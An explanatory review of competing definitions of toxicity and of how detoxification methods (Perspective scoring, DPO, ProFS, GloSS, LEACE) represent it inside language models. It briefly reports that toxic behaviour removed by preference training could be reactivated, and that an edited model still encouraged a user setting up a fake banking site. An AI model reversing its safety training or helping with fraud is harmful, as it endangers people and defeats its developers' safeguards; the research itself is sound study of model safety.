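# Competing definitions of toxicity and how language model safety methods represent them

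## What toxicity means and how it becomes a score

In research on online speech and language models, toxicity is an umbrella term for rude, abusive or hateful language. Nearly everyone would call a death threat toxic, but judgments differ on sentences such as "You Scots never buy a round." A forum that bans generalisations about nationalities would delete it, while a court applying a law against incitement to hatred would almost certainly not punish it. A Scot might take it as an old joke from a friend and a tiresome one from a stranger, while an outsider might see an insult in both cases.

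People who build language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce new text) have to settle millions of such cases. They decide which texts to drop from the training data, which answers to discourage, and how to test whether the finished model still insults people. These decisions require a label or a number for each text, and someone has to choose what that label or number means.

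### Toxicity and hate speech

Hate speech is a narrower term than toxicity. It attacks people for belonging to a group, usually one defined by a protected characteristic such as race, religion or disability. "Stop whining and read the article" is rude to one person but attacks no group, so it may count as toxic but hardly as hate speech. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, which examines a decade of research with Google's toxicity tool, Perspective API. They warn that a tool for measuring toxicity does not automatically measure hate speech.

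Researchers have often used Perspective's toxicity score as a measure of related concepts, such as hate speech. In the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, some researchers used the score to measure toxic language, as its makers intended. Others used one of Perspective's narrower scores, for attacks on identity, as a proxy for hate speech, and usually acknowledged the difference. The reviewers worry most about papers that used the toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning any difference. The difference can be large. Gervais and colleagues, whom the reviewers cite, compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of incivility, and even at its best setting the tool reached an F1 score of only 0.33. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets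 that were flagged; 1 is perfect.) Perspective also systematically missed hate speech that relies on background knowledge instead of abusive words.

The broader word has spread nonetheless. Bortone and Pasta (2026) write in *From Hate Speech to Toxicity* that it developed mainly in computational studies, content moderation and platform policies, which use it to describe and measure harmful communication. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built Perspective, says it preferred "toxicity" to "abuse" and "hate speech" for practical and scientific reasons.

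### From a contested idea to a definition

Social scientists who study measurement distinguish a concept, a construct and an instrument. A concept is a broad and often contested notion, a construct is an explicit statement of what to measure, and an instrument is the method used to measure it. Poverty, for example, is a concept. One construct of it is an income below 60% of the national median, and a household survey is an instrument for measuring that. Two surveys can produce different results because they measure the same construct differently or, even if both are flawless, because they use different constructs.

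Perspective is an unusually well-documented example of all this. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free service that websites and researchers could use to give a comment a score between 0 and 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores comments for severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language. Jigsaw defines each of these categories in a sentence, but Hartmann and colleagues object that it never explains how these categories relate to toxicity as a whole or whether the list is complete.

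The definition sets one condition on a comment's manner and another on its effect. The second is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed toxic content from social media feeds, people spent less time there. Saveski and colleagues found that toxic conversations on Twitter had larger and deeper reply trees than other conversations. Hartmann and colleagues conclude from such results that the same content repels some readers and engages others, so the construct wrongly attributes to the text something that belongs to its readers. This seems right, but engagement figures alone cannot settle it, because a comment may draw in many readers and still drive out the few it was aimed at.

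A second difficulty is how raters labeled the comments used to train the model. The published definition requires a comment to meet both conditions, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the annotation scheme required only one, so a rater could call a comment toxic for its rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone. Conversation AI, the research effort that Jigsaw started with another Google team, likewise describes the early model as scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people have called toxic *or* likely to make them leave.

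Suppose that of 100 comments, 20 are rude, 15 would drive somebody away, and 10 of these do both. The published definition requires both properties and covers 10 comments, while the annotation scheme requires only one and covers 25. "The referee was a blind idiot", under a match report, fits only the annotation scheme because it is rude but drives nobody away. A courteous argument for expelling a minority also fits only the annotation scheme, because it would drive somebody away without being rude. The mismatch is easy to overlook because Jigsaw's own researchers use the published wording when they describe the rating task, as Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues do in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). Their raters chose among "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" and "not toxic", and answered a separate question about identity attacks, meaning negative or hateful comments that target someone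 because of their identity.

### From ratings to a decision

Several people usually rate each comment, and researchers then combine their labels, a step called aggregation. VentureBeat, in *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, reported that 3 to 10 people saw each comment in one of Jigsaw's collections, and that the aim was to train models to predict the probability that an individual finds a comment toxic. Under that approach, a comment that seven of ten raters call toxic has a target score of 0.7. Other researchers use a vote. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, works with 1.25 million news comments and counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. For most of the comments, that means two of four raters.

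The choice of method affects the findings. In Yue's data, replies to toxic comments are 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments when the labels come from all of a comment's raters, but 1.63 times as likely when the label comes from only one rater.

A classifier is a model that learns from such labels and then gives new texts a label or a score. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a Perspective score does not correspond to how many raters agree, how severe a comment is, or how common such comments are, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten people would object. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which exactly half the comments were toxic, a proportion not found in any real forum.

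A short calculation roughly shows the effect of the normalisation. In a half-toxic collection, a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. A majority of raters called 7.6% of the news comments that Yue studied toxic, so the odds before anyone reads a comment are about 0.082 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 in the balanced collection. Multiplying 9 by 0.082 gives odds of roughly 0.74 to 1, or a probability of about 43%. This assumes, generously, that the score is an accurate probability in the balanced collection. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only 50% of participants agreed with Perspective when it put the likelihood of toxicity at 90%. That figure is close to 43%, but disagreement among the participants could explain it equally well.

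Acting on a score requires a threshold, the value at which a text counts as toxic. By default, the commenting software in Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* rejects comments that score above 0.8. Researchers have often used 0.7, often without reporting it. A comment that scores 0.75 would stay up on a site with Coral's default but count as toxic in a study that used 0.7. The sample comment in Google's *Get started with Perspective API* scores 0.9, which is above both thresholds. Conversation AI advised against using the scores for automated moderation at all, because the models make too many errors, and suggested using them to help human moderators choose what to review.

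Thresholds can also hide differences between scores. In an early test, described in *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, AlgorithmWatch sent Perspective two versions of a harmless sentence agreeing with a previous comment. The version that began "As a Black woman" scored 32%, and the one that began "As a French man" scored 3%. Both comments would have passed under either threshold above, and a user would not have seen the difference. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports an 86% gain in accuracy from setting the threshold separately for each person. But a personal threshold does not change how the classifier ranks sentences, so it cannot correct the order of two sentences ranked wrongly.

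Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a comment, without information about its sender, its target or the conversation around it. Its scores also depend on the language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test by Ghosh and colleagues in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### Changing the instrument

Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool. It says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

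After that date, nobody can check an old result by running it again. Even before then, Jigsaw retrained the model without marking the versions. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic continuations, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved in the other direction, although the definition of toxicity had not changed. Researchers also used Perspective to grade models after detoxifying them, so the loss affects those results too. To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets.

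Large language models will probably do much of the labelling from now on, and Yue shows that replacing human raters with a model can change which comments are labelled toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, was given the same four-level question and definitions as the human raters of the news comments. It flagged 22% of the comments, while the raters flagged 7.6%. Much of the excess came from the word "you". Among comments that the raters' majority called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. The corresponding figures for a single human rater, judged against the others, were 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic and changed its answer when "they" replaced "you".

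Replies address somebody more often than opening comments do, and the error therefore turns into a false discovery. Under Haiku's labels toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply; under the raters' labels it falls by 0.12. Yue gives a general formula for such trends, which in words comes to this:

trend under the model = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × trend under the raters + a term for false positives that follow the structure of the conversation + a similar term for true positives.

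The true-positive rate is the share of toxic comments that the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. If a model errs equally often throughout a conversation, the last two terms are zero and the errors only shrink the measured trend. Errors can create a false trend or reverse a real one only if they are more common in some parts of the conversation than in others.

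Lowering Haiku's flag rate to the raters' 7.6% does not remove its false rise. High overall agreement with the raters also gives little protection against a false trend. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is 1 when two labellers agree completely. A model that reaches 0.9 while flagging as many comments as the raters could still produce any trend between −1.30 and +1.65 points per level. "False" here means at odds with the majority of one crowd of raters, who saw each comment without the one it answered. A different crowd or a fuller view of the conversation might have given a different reference point.

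### How written definitions differ

Jigsaw's definition is one of hundreds. The largest comparison in this area covers hate speech, which both laws and companies need to define. In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions from more than 100 cultures and broke them into components using componential analysis, a technique linguists have used since the 1950s. In a textbook example, the components of "father" are "parent" and "male". For hate speech, the components describe the target, the intent or purpose, and the act or means.

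The researchers used automatic keyword extraction to list candidate components. Three annotators then marked each component as present or absent in every definition and added any that the list had missed. A component counted as present only if its word or a derivative appeared, so "abusive" counted for "abuse" but "hurt" did not count for "harm". The annotators' average agreement was 0.64 (Cohen's kappa). Most disagreements came from one annotator overlooking something, so the researchers kept every component that anyone had marked.

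| Source of definitions | Number | Most frequent components |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 116 | race, religion, hate, nationality, ethnicity |
| Wikipedia | 49 | religion, gender, sexual orientation, race, disability |
| Research papers | 29 | gender, religion, sexual orientation, ethnicity, race |
| Dictionaries | 21 | attack, gender, sexual orientation, religion, hate |
| Platform policies | 278 | disability, ethnicity, gender, nationality, race |

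Definitions differ in the targets they name. Gender and sexual orientation are among the five most frequent components of definitions in Wikipedia articles, research papers and dictionaries, but neither is among the top five in laws. Two careful raters would therefore label an attack on gay people differently if one used the definition in a typical statute and the other used the definition in a typical research paper. Some definitions list grounds, aims and methods at length, while others refer only to speech that expresses hatred of a group.

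The total of 493 definitions overstates their variety. More than half are platform policies, which are the same few texts in many translations. Wikipedia articles often rely on the Cambridge Dictionary, and 17 of 30 research papers took their definition from another paper, a law or a platform. The word rule exaggerates disagreement because it records a difference wherever two authors chose different synonyms. The disagreement about targets remains after allowing for both copying and synonyms, because the words for targets have fewer substitutes.

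A borrowed definition can also be a poor fit for the place where it is used. Mulki and colleagues collected tweets in Levantine Arabic, which is spoken in Syria, Jordan and neighbouring countries, but took their definition of hate speech from an encyclopedia of the American constitution. That definition names gender and sexual orientation, which Korre and colleagues did not find in the laws of Syria, Jordan or Israel. This contrast holds, but Korre and colleagues' coding of the laws is rougher than their table suggests. They record race as the only target in Syria's law, although the article they quote also covers sectarian strife. Counting terms can also miss how a law uses them: they record religion as a target in Israel's law, although the quoted text mentions it only to exempt scripture and worship.

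### Toxicity as a function of four arguments

To keep these sources of variation apart, let t(x, c, r, p) be the toxicity of a text x in a context c, as a rater r judges it under a written rule p. The value may be 0, 1, or a number in between. Context includes who is speaking, to whom, where, and what came before. In the opening example, x is "You Scots never buy a round" throughout. Moving from the friend to the stranger changes c, moving from the Scot to the outsider changes r, and moving from the forum's rule to the law changes p.

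Other work supports roughly this division. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, gathered 98 definitions of hate speech from papers, laws and platforms, interviewed seven researchers, and had ten experts sort the resulting themes into eight facets. These were speaker, target, content, context, impact, intention, language style, and a category for the rest. Content and style belong to x, while speaker, target and context belong to c. Intention is harder to place because a rater has to infer it from both text and context. Impact depends on who reads the text, so it also involves r. The choice of which facets count belongs to p.

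In this notation Perspective's score comes out, very roughly, as

s(x) ≈ the average over raters r of t(x, no context, r, p₀),

where p₀ is the annotation scheme. A site then flags x if s(x) passes the threshold. Three of the four arguments have gone by the time anyone sees the number: Jigsaw fixed the rule, left out the context and averaged over the raters. The result is a function of the text alone.

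An argument of t matters if changing it alone can change the value of t. Context, for example, matters if t(x, c, r, p) differs from t(x, c′, r, p) for some text x. Few people would deny that every argument matters in this weak sense. The disagreement is over which arguments a safety method can acceptably leave out, and there are four views on this question.

People who favour one shared definition hold that t(x) is enough. They can grant that raters and settings vary and still hold that the variation is small, mostly error, or acceptable in exchange for a model that behaves the same everywhere. People who want a method to represent the raters keep r, so that the output is a spread of judgments or the judgment of a particular group. Defenders of the written rule keep p and want to give the model the rule together with the text, so that changing the rule changes the verdict. People who take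 the speech event as the unit hold that t(x) has no definite value until someone specifies c.

A system can keep more than one of these definitions, but each has its own requirements. A tool that uses context needs personal data about speakers and targets. One that represents raters needs data about who they are, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that such data expose the people least able to bear the risk. A rule needs an author with the authority to write it. Scoring the text alone requires less, which surely explains some of its popularity.

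### What the score becomes inside a model

A classifier such as Perspective scores finished text, but many safety methods alter the language model that would produce the text.

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents the input as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called an activation. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Texts that the model treats alike tend to have activations near each other.

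If toxic and non-toxic texts lie in different regions, they differ along some direction. The simplest way to find it is to subtract the average activation of many non-toxic texts from the average activation of many toxic ones. Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per text. If the toxic average is (3, 1) and the non-toxic average is (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), so the toxic direction points along the first number. A new text with the activation (2.5, 4) is at 2.5 along this direction, closer to the toxic average at 3 than to the non-toxic average at 1. Its second number doesn't affect this result. Real activations are much messier, and the two groups usually overlap.

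A single direction may not be enough to represent toxicity. Threats might differ from harmless texts along one direction and insults along another, and two such directions span a plane. With more directions, the set of all points reachable by combining them is called a toxic subspace. Concept erasure commonly works on a direction or subspace of this kind, changing representations so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen label from them.

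Directions are computed from labels that raters assign by following a rule. If the Scots and the outsiders each labelled the training texts, the two sets of averages would probably differ, and so would the two directions. An engineer couldn't tell from the vector alone which group's labels produced it.

Preference training uses pairs of texts, often two answers to the same request, with one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. It makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without first training a separate model to score the answers. To make a model less toxic, developers mark the toxic answer in each pair as rejected and the harmless one as preferred. The pairs need not include a definition of toxicity, so what counts as toxic depends on how a person, or a classifier with a threshold, sorts the answers.

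## The case for one shared definition removed from the model

The case for a single definition rests on a large set of sentences that almost everyone agrees are toxic. A text belongs to this shared core if t(x, c, r, p) is close to 1 for nearly every context, rater and rule that anyone would seriously propose. Death threats belong to the core, with rare exceptions such as a line in a crime novel, but the remark about Scots does not. For texts in the core, c, r and p make no practical difference, so t(x) is sufficient. A developer can therefore remove the core from a model before deciding how to treat disputed cases like the remark about Scots.

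A fixed standard also makes results comparable. If two laboratories use the same prompts and the same classifier, anyone can see whose model scores lower for toxicity. If each audience had its own standard, every model would need a separate test for each audience, and a developer whose model did badly could always say that the testers had picked the wrong standard.

Editing the model also has practical advantages over filtering its answers. A filter is a second program that checks each answer before a user sees it. This adds time to every answer, and anyone who downloads an openly published model can run the model without the filter. Model editing changes the weights, the stored numbers that determine what the model computes, so copies of the edited model include the change and it adds no time when the model runs. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language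 Models* (2026) describes the result as a new checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, that people can reuse.

Engineers who build these methods assume a single definition of toxicity, usually by adopting labels that someone else collected, and seldom argue for it. The assumption is reasonable if toxic texts share some compact feature inside a model, and if that feature corresponds to what the competing definitions have in common rather than just to one group of raters' habits.

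### A common feature across collections

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji provide the most direct evidence for a common feature in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace* (2021). They used BERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors. To isolate toxicity from subject matter, they had a classifier blank out the most toxic words in each sentence until the sentence no longer looked toxic. For example, it blanked out "idiot" in "You're a complete idiot if that's what you think". They then subtracted the blanked sentence's vector from the original's. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, reduced these differences to a subspace of seven dimensions.

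They did this separately for comments on Wikipedia, comments on news sites, and web text from RealToxicityPrompts. For each collection they also trained a classifier on BERT's vectors and set aside 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic texts. A subspace learned from one collection transferred well to the others, which it should not have done if each collection had its own kind of toxicity. The Wikipedia classifier recognised 867 of its 1,000 toxic comments at first, but only 1 after the researchers removed the subspace learned from news comments. Transfer was weakest from web text to Wikipedia, where the classifier still recognised 170.

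This is good evidence that toxicity has a common feature across sources of text, but much weaker evidence that it has one across definitions. Jigsaw helped produce all three sets of labels. Its researchers helped collect the ratings of Wikipedia and news comments, and its Perspective API scored the web text. Wang and colleagues also kept only clear cases. From the news comments, for example, they took those that more than 75% of raters had called toxic and those that nobody had. Defenders of the shared core would welcome that choice, since the core consists of clear cases, but the result is little help in estimating how many of a model's bad outputs are clear cases.

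The study also has a technical gap, because the researchers trained their classifiers before the removal and did not retrain them afterwards. After the removal, the classifiers labelled nearly every text non-toxic, and their accuracy fell to little better than 50%. A new classifier trained on the altered vectors might have detected traces of toxicity that the old ones had not learned to use. The researchers tested only classification because they thought that generating text would make it harder to see the effect of the subspace itself.

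### Vectors that promote toxic words

To see how a similar feature could affect what a model writes, one needs a little more detail about how it computes. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, also called an MLP, which takes the current activation and adds something to it. What it adds is a weighted sum:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The value vectors v₁, v₂, … are part of the weights, so they stay the same for every input, while the coefficients m₁, m₂, … depend on the text so far. Every word in the vocabulary also has a vector, and adding a value vector to the activation makes a word more likely if the word's vector points in roughly the same direction. Researchers can therefore list the words that any value vector promotes.

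In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for value vectors related to toxicity in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers and 4,096 value vectors in each. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads an activation, on about half a million comments released by Jigsaw with toxicity labels. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Because the probe is a single vector, they could then search for the value vectors closest to it in direction.

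The vectors differ in the words they promote. One promotes swearwords together with "garbage" and "trash". Another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". Obscenity, contempt and moral condemnation thus have partly separate vectors even in a small model. Nearly everyone would put some of the first group in the shared core, at least when the words are aimed at someone, but the words in the third group might appear in a newspaper editorial.

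To test whether the vectors cause toxic output, the researchers gave GPT-2 the 1,199 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts most likely to provoke it and subtracted one vector from the last layer's activation as the model generated text. The continuations' average Perspective score was 0.453 without intervention, 0.245 with the probe vector subtracted, and 0.305 with the single value vector for swearwords and "garbage" subtracted. Subtracting that value vector also changed the most likely next word after "Holy" from an obscenity to "Cow".

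Lee and colleagues also trained the model with DPO, the preference training method described above, which brought the score down to 0.208. The weights barely changed, and the toxic value vectors were still in place. Small changes spread over many layers had shifted the activations just enough to keep the coefficients of those vectors low. The researchers then found a simple way to reactivate the vectors and bring the toxic output back. This gives anyone who wants to remove toxicity, rather than just avoid it, a reason to edit the weights directly.

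### ProFS, step by step

*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes such an edit, called ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces). It uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts and requires no training. The following procedure is applied to each layer being edited.

The method runs both texts of every pair through the model and records an activation for each. The toxic activations form the rows of a matrix X⁺, and the non-toxic ones form the rows of X⁻. Their difference is T₀ = X⁺ − X⁻.

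The mean direction μ is the average of the non-toxic activations. In GPT-2 it promotes commas, "and", "the" and other very frequent tokens, which the model can hardly do without. To protect this direction, the method removes it from the differences T₀, giving T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²), where I is the identity matrix.

The method finds the main directions by applying singular value decomposition to T. This returns perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, v₃, …, starting with the one that accounts for the largest share of the differences. The method keeps the first k and forms P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_kv_kᵀ, the matrix that projects any vector onto the toxic subspace.

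*Edit.* Replace the matrix W that holds the layer's value vectors by

W_edited = (I − P)W.

A two-dimensional example shows what the last step does. Suppose the toxic direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and one value vector is w = (5, 5). The component of w along v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so Pw = 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting this from w leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no toxic component because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The edit doesn't change a value vector such as (4, −3), which is already at right angles to v. After the edit, no combination of value vectors in that layer can move an activation along v in either direction.

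The justification for the first three steps is a model of what an activation contains:

toxic text: x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + context + noise
non-toxic text: x⁻ = a⁻μ + context + noise

Subtraction cancels the context that the two texts of a pair share, and centring cancels μ. This leaves Bf plus noise, from which singular value decomposition recovers the space spanned by the columns of B, more accurately with more pairs. The equations assume a single definition of toxicity, because f may differ from text to text but there is only one B, which cannot vary with the rater, the rule or the setting. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that opinions about toxicity vary a good deal. They treat the variation as noise in the labels, which does not affect ProFS because swapping the labels of a pair only reverses the sign of a row in T.

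Uppaal and colleagues took their pairs from Lee and colleagues, who had GPT-2 continue passages from Wikipedia twice, once normally and once with a technique that steered it towards text their probe classified as toxic. The probe was trained on labels from Jigsaw's raters. ProFS therefore gets its definition of toxicity from those raters indirectly, through the probe and then the generated text, and some of the definition was lost in the process. One supposedly toxic text in the set merely calls some episodes of a game series great. To score the results, Uppaal and colleagues used Detoxify, an open-source classifier also trained on Jigsaw's comments. Because the edit and the classifier share a definition, the scores can show whether the edit worked by that definition, but not whether the definition is sound.

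### What ProFS achieved

On GPT-2 medium, with the same 1,199 prompts, the results were these:

| Version of GPT-2 medium | Pairs used | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 36.4% | 29.9 |
| ProFS | 500 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| ProFS without removing the mean | 500 | 9.9% | 94.9 |

Toxicity is Detoxify's score for the continuations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia, so lower is better. ProFS removed almost twice as much toxicity as DPO with a quarter of the data, but prediction was slightly worse. With 50 pairs, ProFS lowered toxicity to 30.6%, while DPO had hardly any effect. A ProFS edit with 500 pairs took 16 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with about three minutes for DPO.

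The last row of the table shows that a low toxicity score can be misleading. Without the centring step, the score falls to 9.9%, by far the lowest in the table, because the model has largely stopped producing English. It continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin" and what looks like an invented Latin name. The choice of layers also matters, since editing layers 15 to 24 gave the result in the table, but applying the same procedure to layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.6%.

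The researchers removed two directions from GPT-2. The first promotes obscenities, and the second promotes "damn" and "stupid" together with "really" and "kinda". They left in the third and fourth, which concern topics such as disclaimers and globalization. The non-toxic texts in the pairs resemble encyclopedia articles and the toxic ones do not, so the removed subspace probably represents casual style as well as abuse.

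DExperts reduced toxicity more than ProFS did in the comparison, to 13.9%. It uses other models to help choose each word, so it needs more computation for every answer, and it made the text noticeably less fluent. The case for ProFS is that it needs few resources and the edited model runs exactly like the original.

Uppaal and colleagues tried a few prompts on edited versions of Mistral 7B, a larger model. The edited model could still explain where a well-known obscenity comes from and why slurs hurt people, so the edit had not stopped it from discussing offensive language. They also report that it refused malicious requests that contained no rude words. But their examples, breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and setting up a fake banking site, involve crimes rather than toxic language, and the second answer goes on to tell the user that "you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed".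 These prompts leave open whether the edit removes only rude words or also politely worded toxicity.

### Newer models and later edits

Uppaal and colleagues edited GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, and models from 2021 to 2023 with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Two later papers from one group provide more recent evidence.

*GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) begins with a weakness of the earlier work, which attributed toxic output to value vectors. Deleting the most toxic of these vectors does not stop toxic output. In *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), switching off the 500 most toxic value vectors lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. A two-dimensional example shows why. If the first axis is the toxic direction, deleting the value vector (3, 0) can still leave (1, 2) and (1, −2),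 whose sum, (2, 0), is purely toxic. Projecting out the toxic direction changes them to (0, 2) and (0, −2), and no combination of those has a toxic component. This supports removing a whole subspace, as ProFS does.

The GloSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression) paper criticizes ProFS for looking for a subspace in each layer separately. In the small Qwen3 model, the strongest difference between toxic and non-toxic texts corresponds to swearwords in layers 21 and 22, but to words like "Conference" and "Broadcasting" in layer 27, so an edit to layer 27 would remove something other than toxicity. GloSS therefore collects candidate directions from all layers, as ProFS does, then lists the words each direction promotes and counts how many are on a list of bad words. It combines the directions with unusually high counts into one subspace and projects that subspace out of a chosen layer and every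 layer above it.

In the 2025 experiments GloSS lowered toxicity further than ProFS on all four models, with about the same perplexity. For Mistral 7B the score was 0.425 originally, 0.304 after ProFS and 0.271 after GloSS. On OPT 6.7B, ProFS had achieved very little (0.465 to 0.435), and GloSS reached 0.352. The 2026 experiments used newer models:

| Model | Original | DPO | ProFS | GloSS | Self-examination |
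|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452 (10.6) | 0.392 (11.3) | 0.317 (12.5) | 0.253 (11.4) | 0.243 (10.6) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.469 (9.7) | 0.292 (9.9) | 0.227 (10.8) | 0.214 (10.1) | 0.242 (9.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 (9.7) | 0.275 (10.7) | 0.296 (11.6) | 0.245 (11.2) | 0.248 (9.7) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 (15.8) | 0.291 (15.2) | 0.231 (18.8) | 0.228 (17.4) | 0.276 (15.9) |

Each cell gives Detoxify's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, followed by perplexity in brackets. GloSS again beats the other changes to the weights, although its lead over ProFS is tiny on Gemma. Removing random subspaces of the same size left toxicity about the same, so the effect comes from the chosen directions.

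Two results in the table weaken the stronger claims for editing. First, the edit reduces toxicity by about half, which is useful but far from removal, perhaps partly because it changes only the feed-forward networks and not the attention mechanism, the other main part of each layer. Second, the method in the last column, which leaves the weights unchanged and has the model check its own answer at run time, does about as well as GloSS on these prompts without worsening perplexity. On a second set of prompts, from PolygloToxicityPrompts, GloSS was ahead on three of these four models. The case for an edit over a run-time check therefore rests mainly on how much computation each needs and who controls the model after release.

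In the 2025 paper, the toxic subspace had 4 dimensions in GPT-2, 5 in GPT-J, 21 in OPT and 45 in Mistral. These are all around 1% or less of the available dimensions, which supports the claim that toxicity is compact. One might expect more similar sizes across models if toxicity had a single core, but the variation may come partly from the method's settings, so it is at most a weak argument against one. The list of bad words is the larger concern, because it determines which directions count as toxic. Duan and colleagues say any other signal of toxicity could replace it.

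None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, and in 2026 the most capable systems were far larger and had gone through long training in how to answer users. Later work has mostly varied the method. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) includes the attention mechanism, and its edit subtracts a rank-one matrix from the weights. The matrix has one input direction, taken from the average toxic activation, and one output direction, taken from the difference between the toxic and non-toxic averages. The correction therefore grows as an input more closely resembles the average toxic one, whereas ProFS removes its directions regardless of the input.

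*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) adjusts the model's activations as it writes instead of permanently editing the model. It finds the directions in the last layer that most affect the probability of toxic words and reduces each activation h along them, giving h − βPh, where P projects onto those directions. Setting β = 1 removes the whole toxic component, and β = 0.5 removes half. An operator can set β differently for a children's tutor and a crime writer's assistant. This is convenient for the operator, but it lacks the permanence that made editing attractive to people who want one standard.

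### Erasing a label exactly

The methods described so far don't guarantee that the toxic label has become unreadable. Concept erasure can, within limits. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023), by researchers at EleutherAI, Bar-Ilan University, ETH Zürich and Booz Allen Hamilton, presents a closed-form method that computes its answer directly from averages and covariances, without any training.

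Let X be an activation and let the label Z be 1 for toxic texts and 0 for the rest. A linear predictor guesses Z from a weighted sum of the numbers in X plus a constant. The central theorem says that the following conditions are equivalent:

- no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss;
- toxic and non-toxic texts have the same average activation;
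- every number in X has zero covariance with Z.

A loss is a penalty for wrong guesses. Convex losses include squared error and the log loss that most classifiers use in training.

For a convex loss, the average penalty over a group of texts is at least as large as the penalty for the group's average guess. A linear predictor's average guess is its guess for the average activation. If toxic and non-toxic texts have the same average activation, both groups therefore have the same average guess, and the predictor can do no better than always giving that guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a constant guess is not optimal, because tilting the predictor slightly towards the toxic average lowers its log loss.

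Many transformations would make the averages equal. Replacing every activation by zero is one of them. LEACE chooses the transformation that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − A⁺QA(x − m),

where m is the average activation. The matrix A "whitens" the data, which means that it stretches and rotates them until they vary equally in all directions. Q projects onto the part of the whitened data that covaries with the label, and A⁺ undoes the whitening. With only two labels that part is a single direction, so LEACE removes at most one, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. The formula then simplifies, provided the covariance matrix of the activations, Σ, has an inverse:

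r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where c lists the covariance of each number in x with the label.

In the toy model with two numbers per text, let the toxic texts be (2, 0) and (4, 2), and the non-toxic ones (0, 0) and (2, 2). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), as before, and the overall average m is (2, 1). The first number has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Only the first number covaries with the label, so c = (0.5, 0). For the toxic text (4, 2), x − m is (2, 1) and the fraction in the formula is 0.5/0.25 = 2, so subtracting 2 × (0.5, 0) moves the text to (3, 2). The other toxic text moves to (1, 0). The non-toxic texts move in the opposite direction, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (2, 2) to (3, 2). Toxic and non-toxic texts now occupy the same two points, so no classifier can tell them apart.

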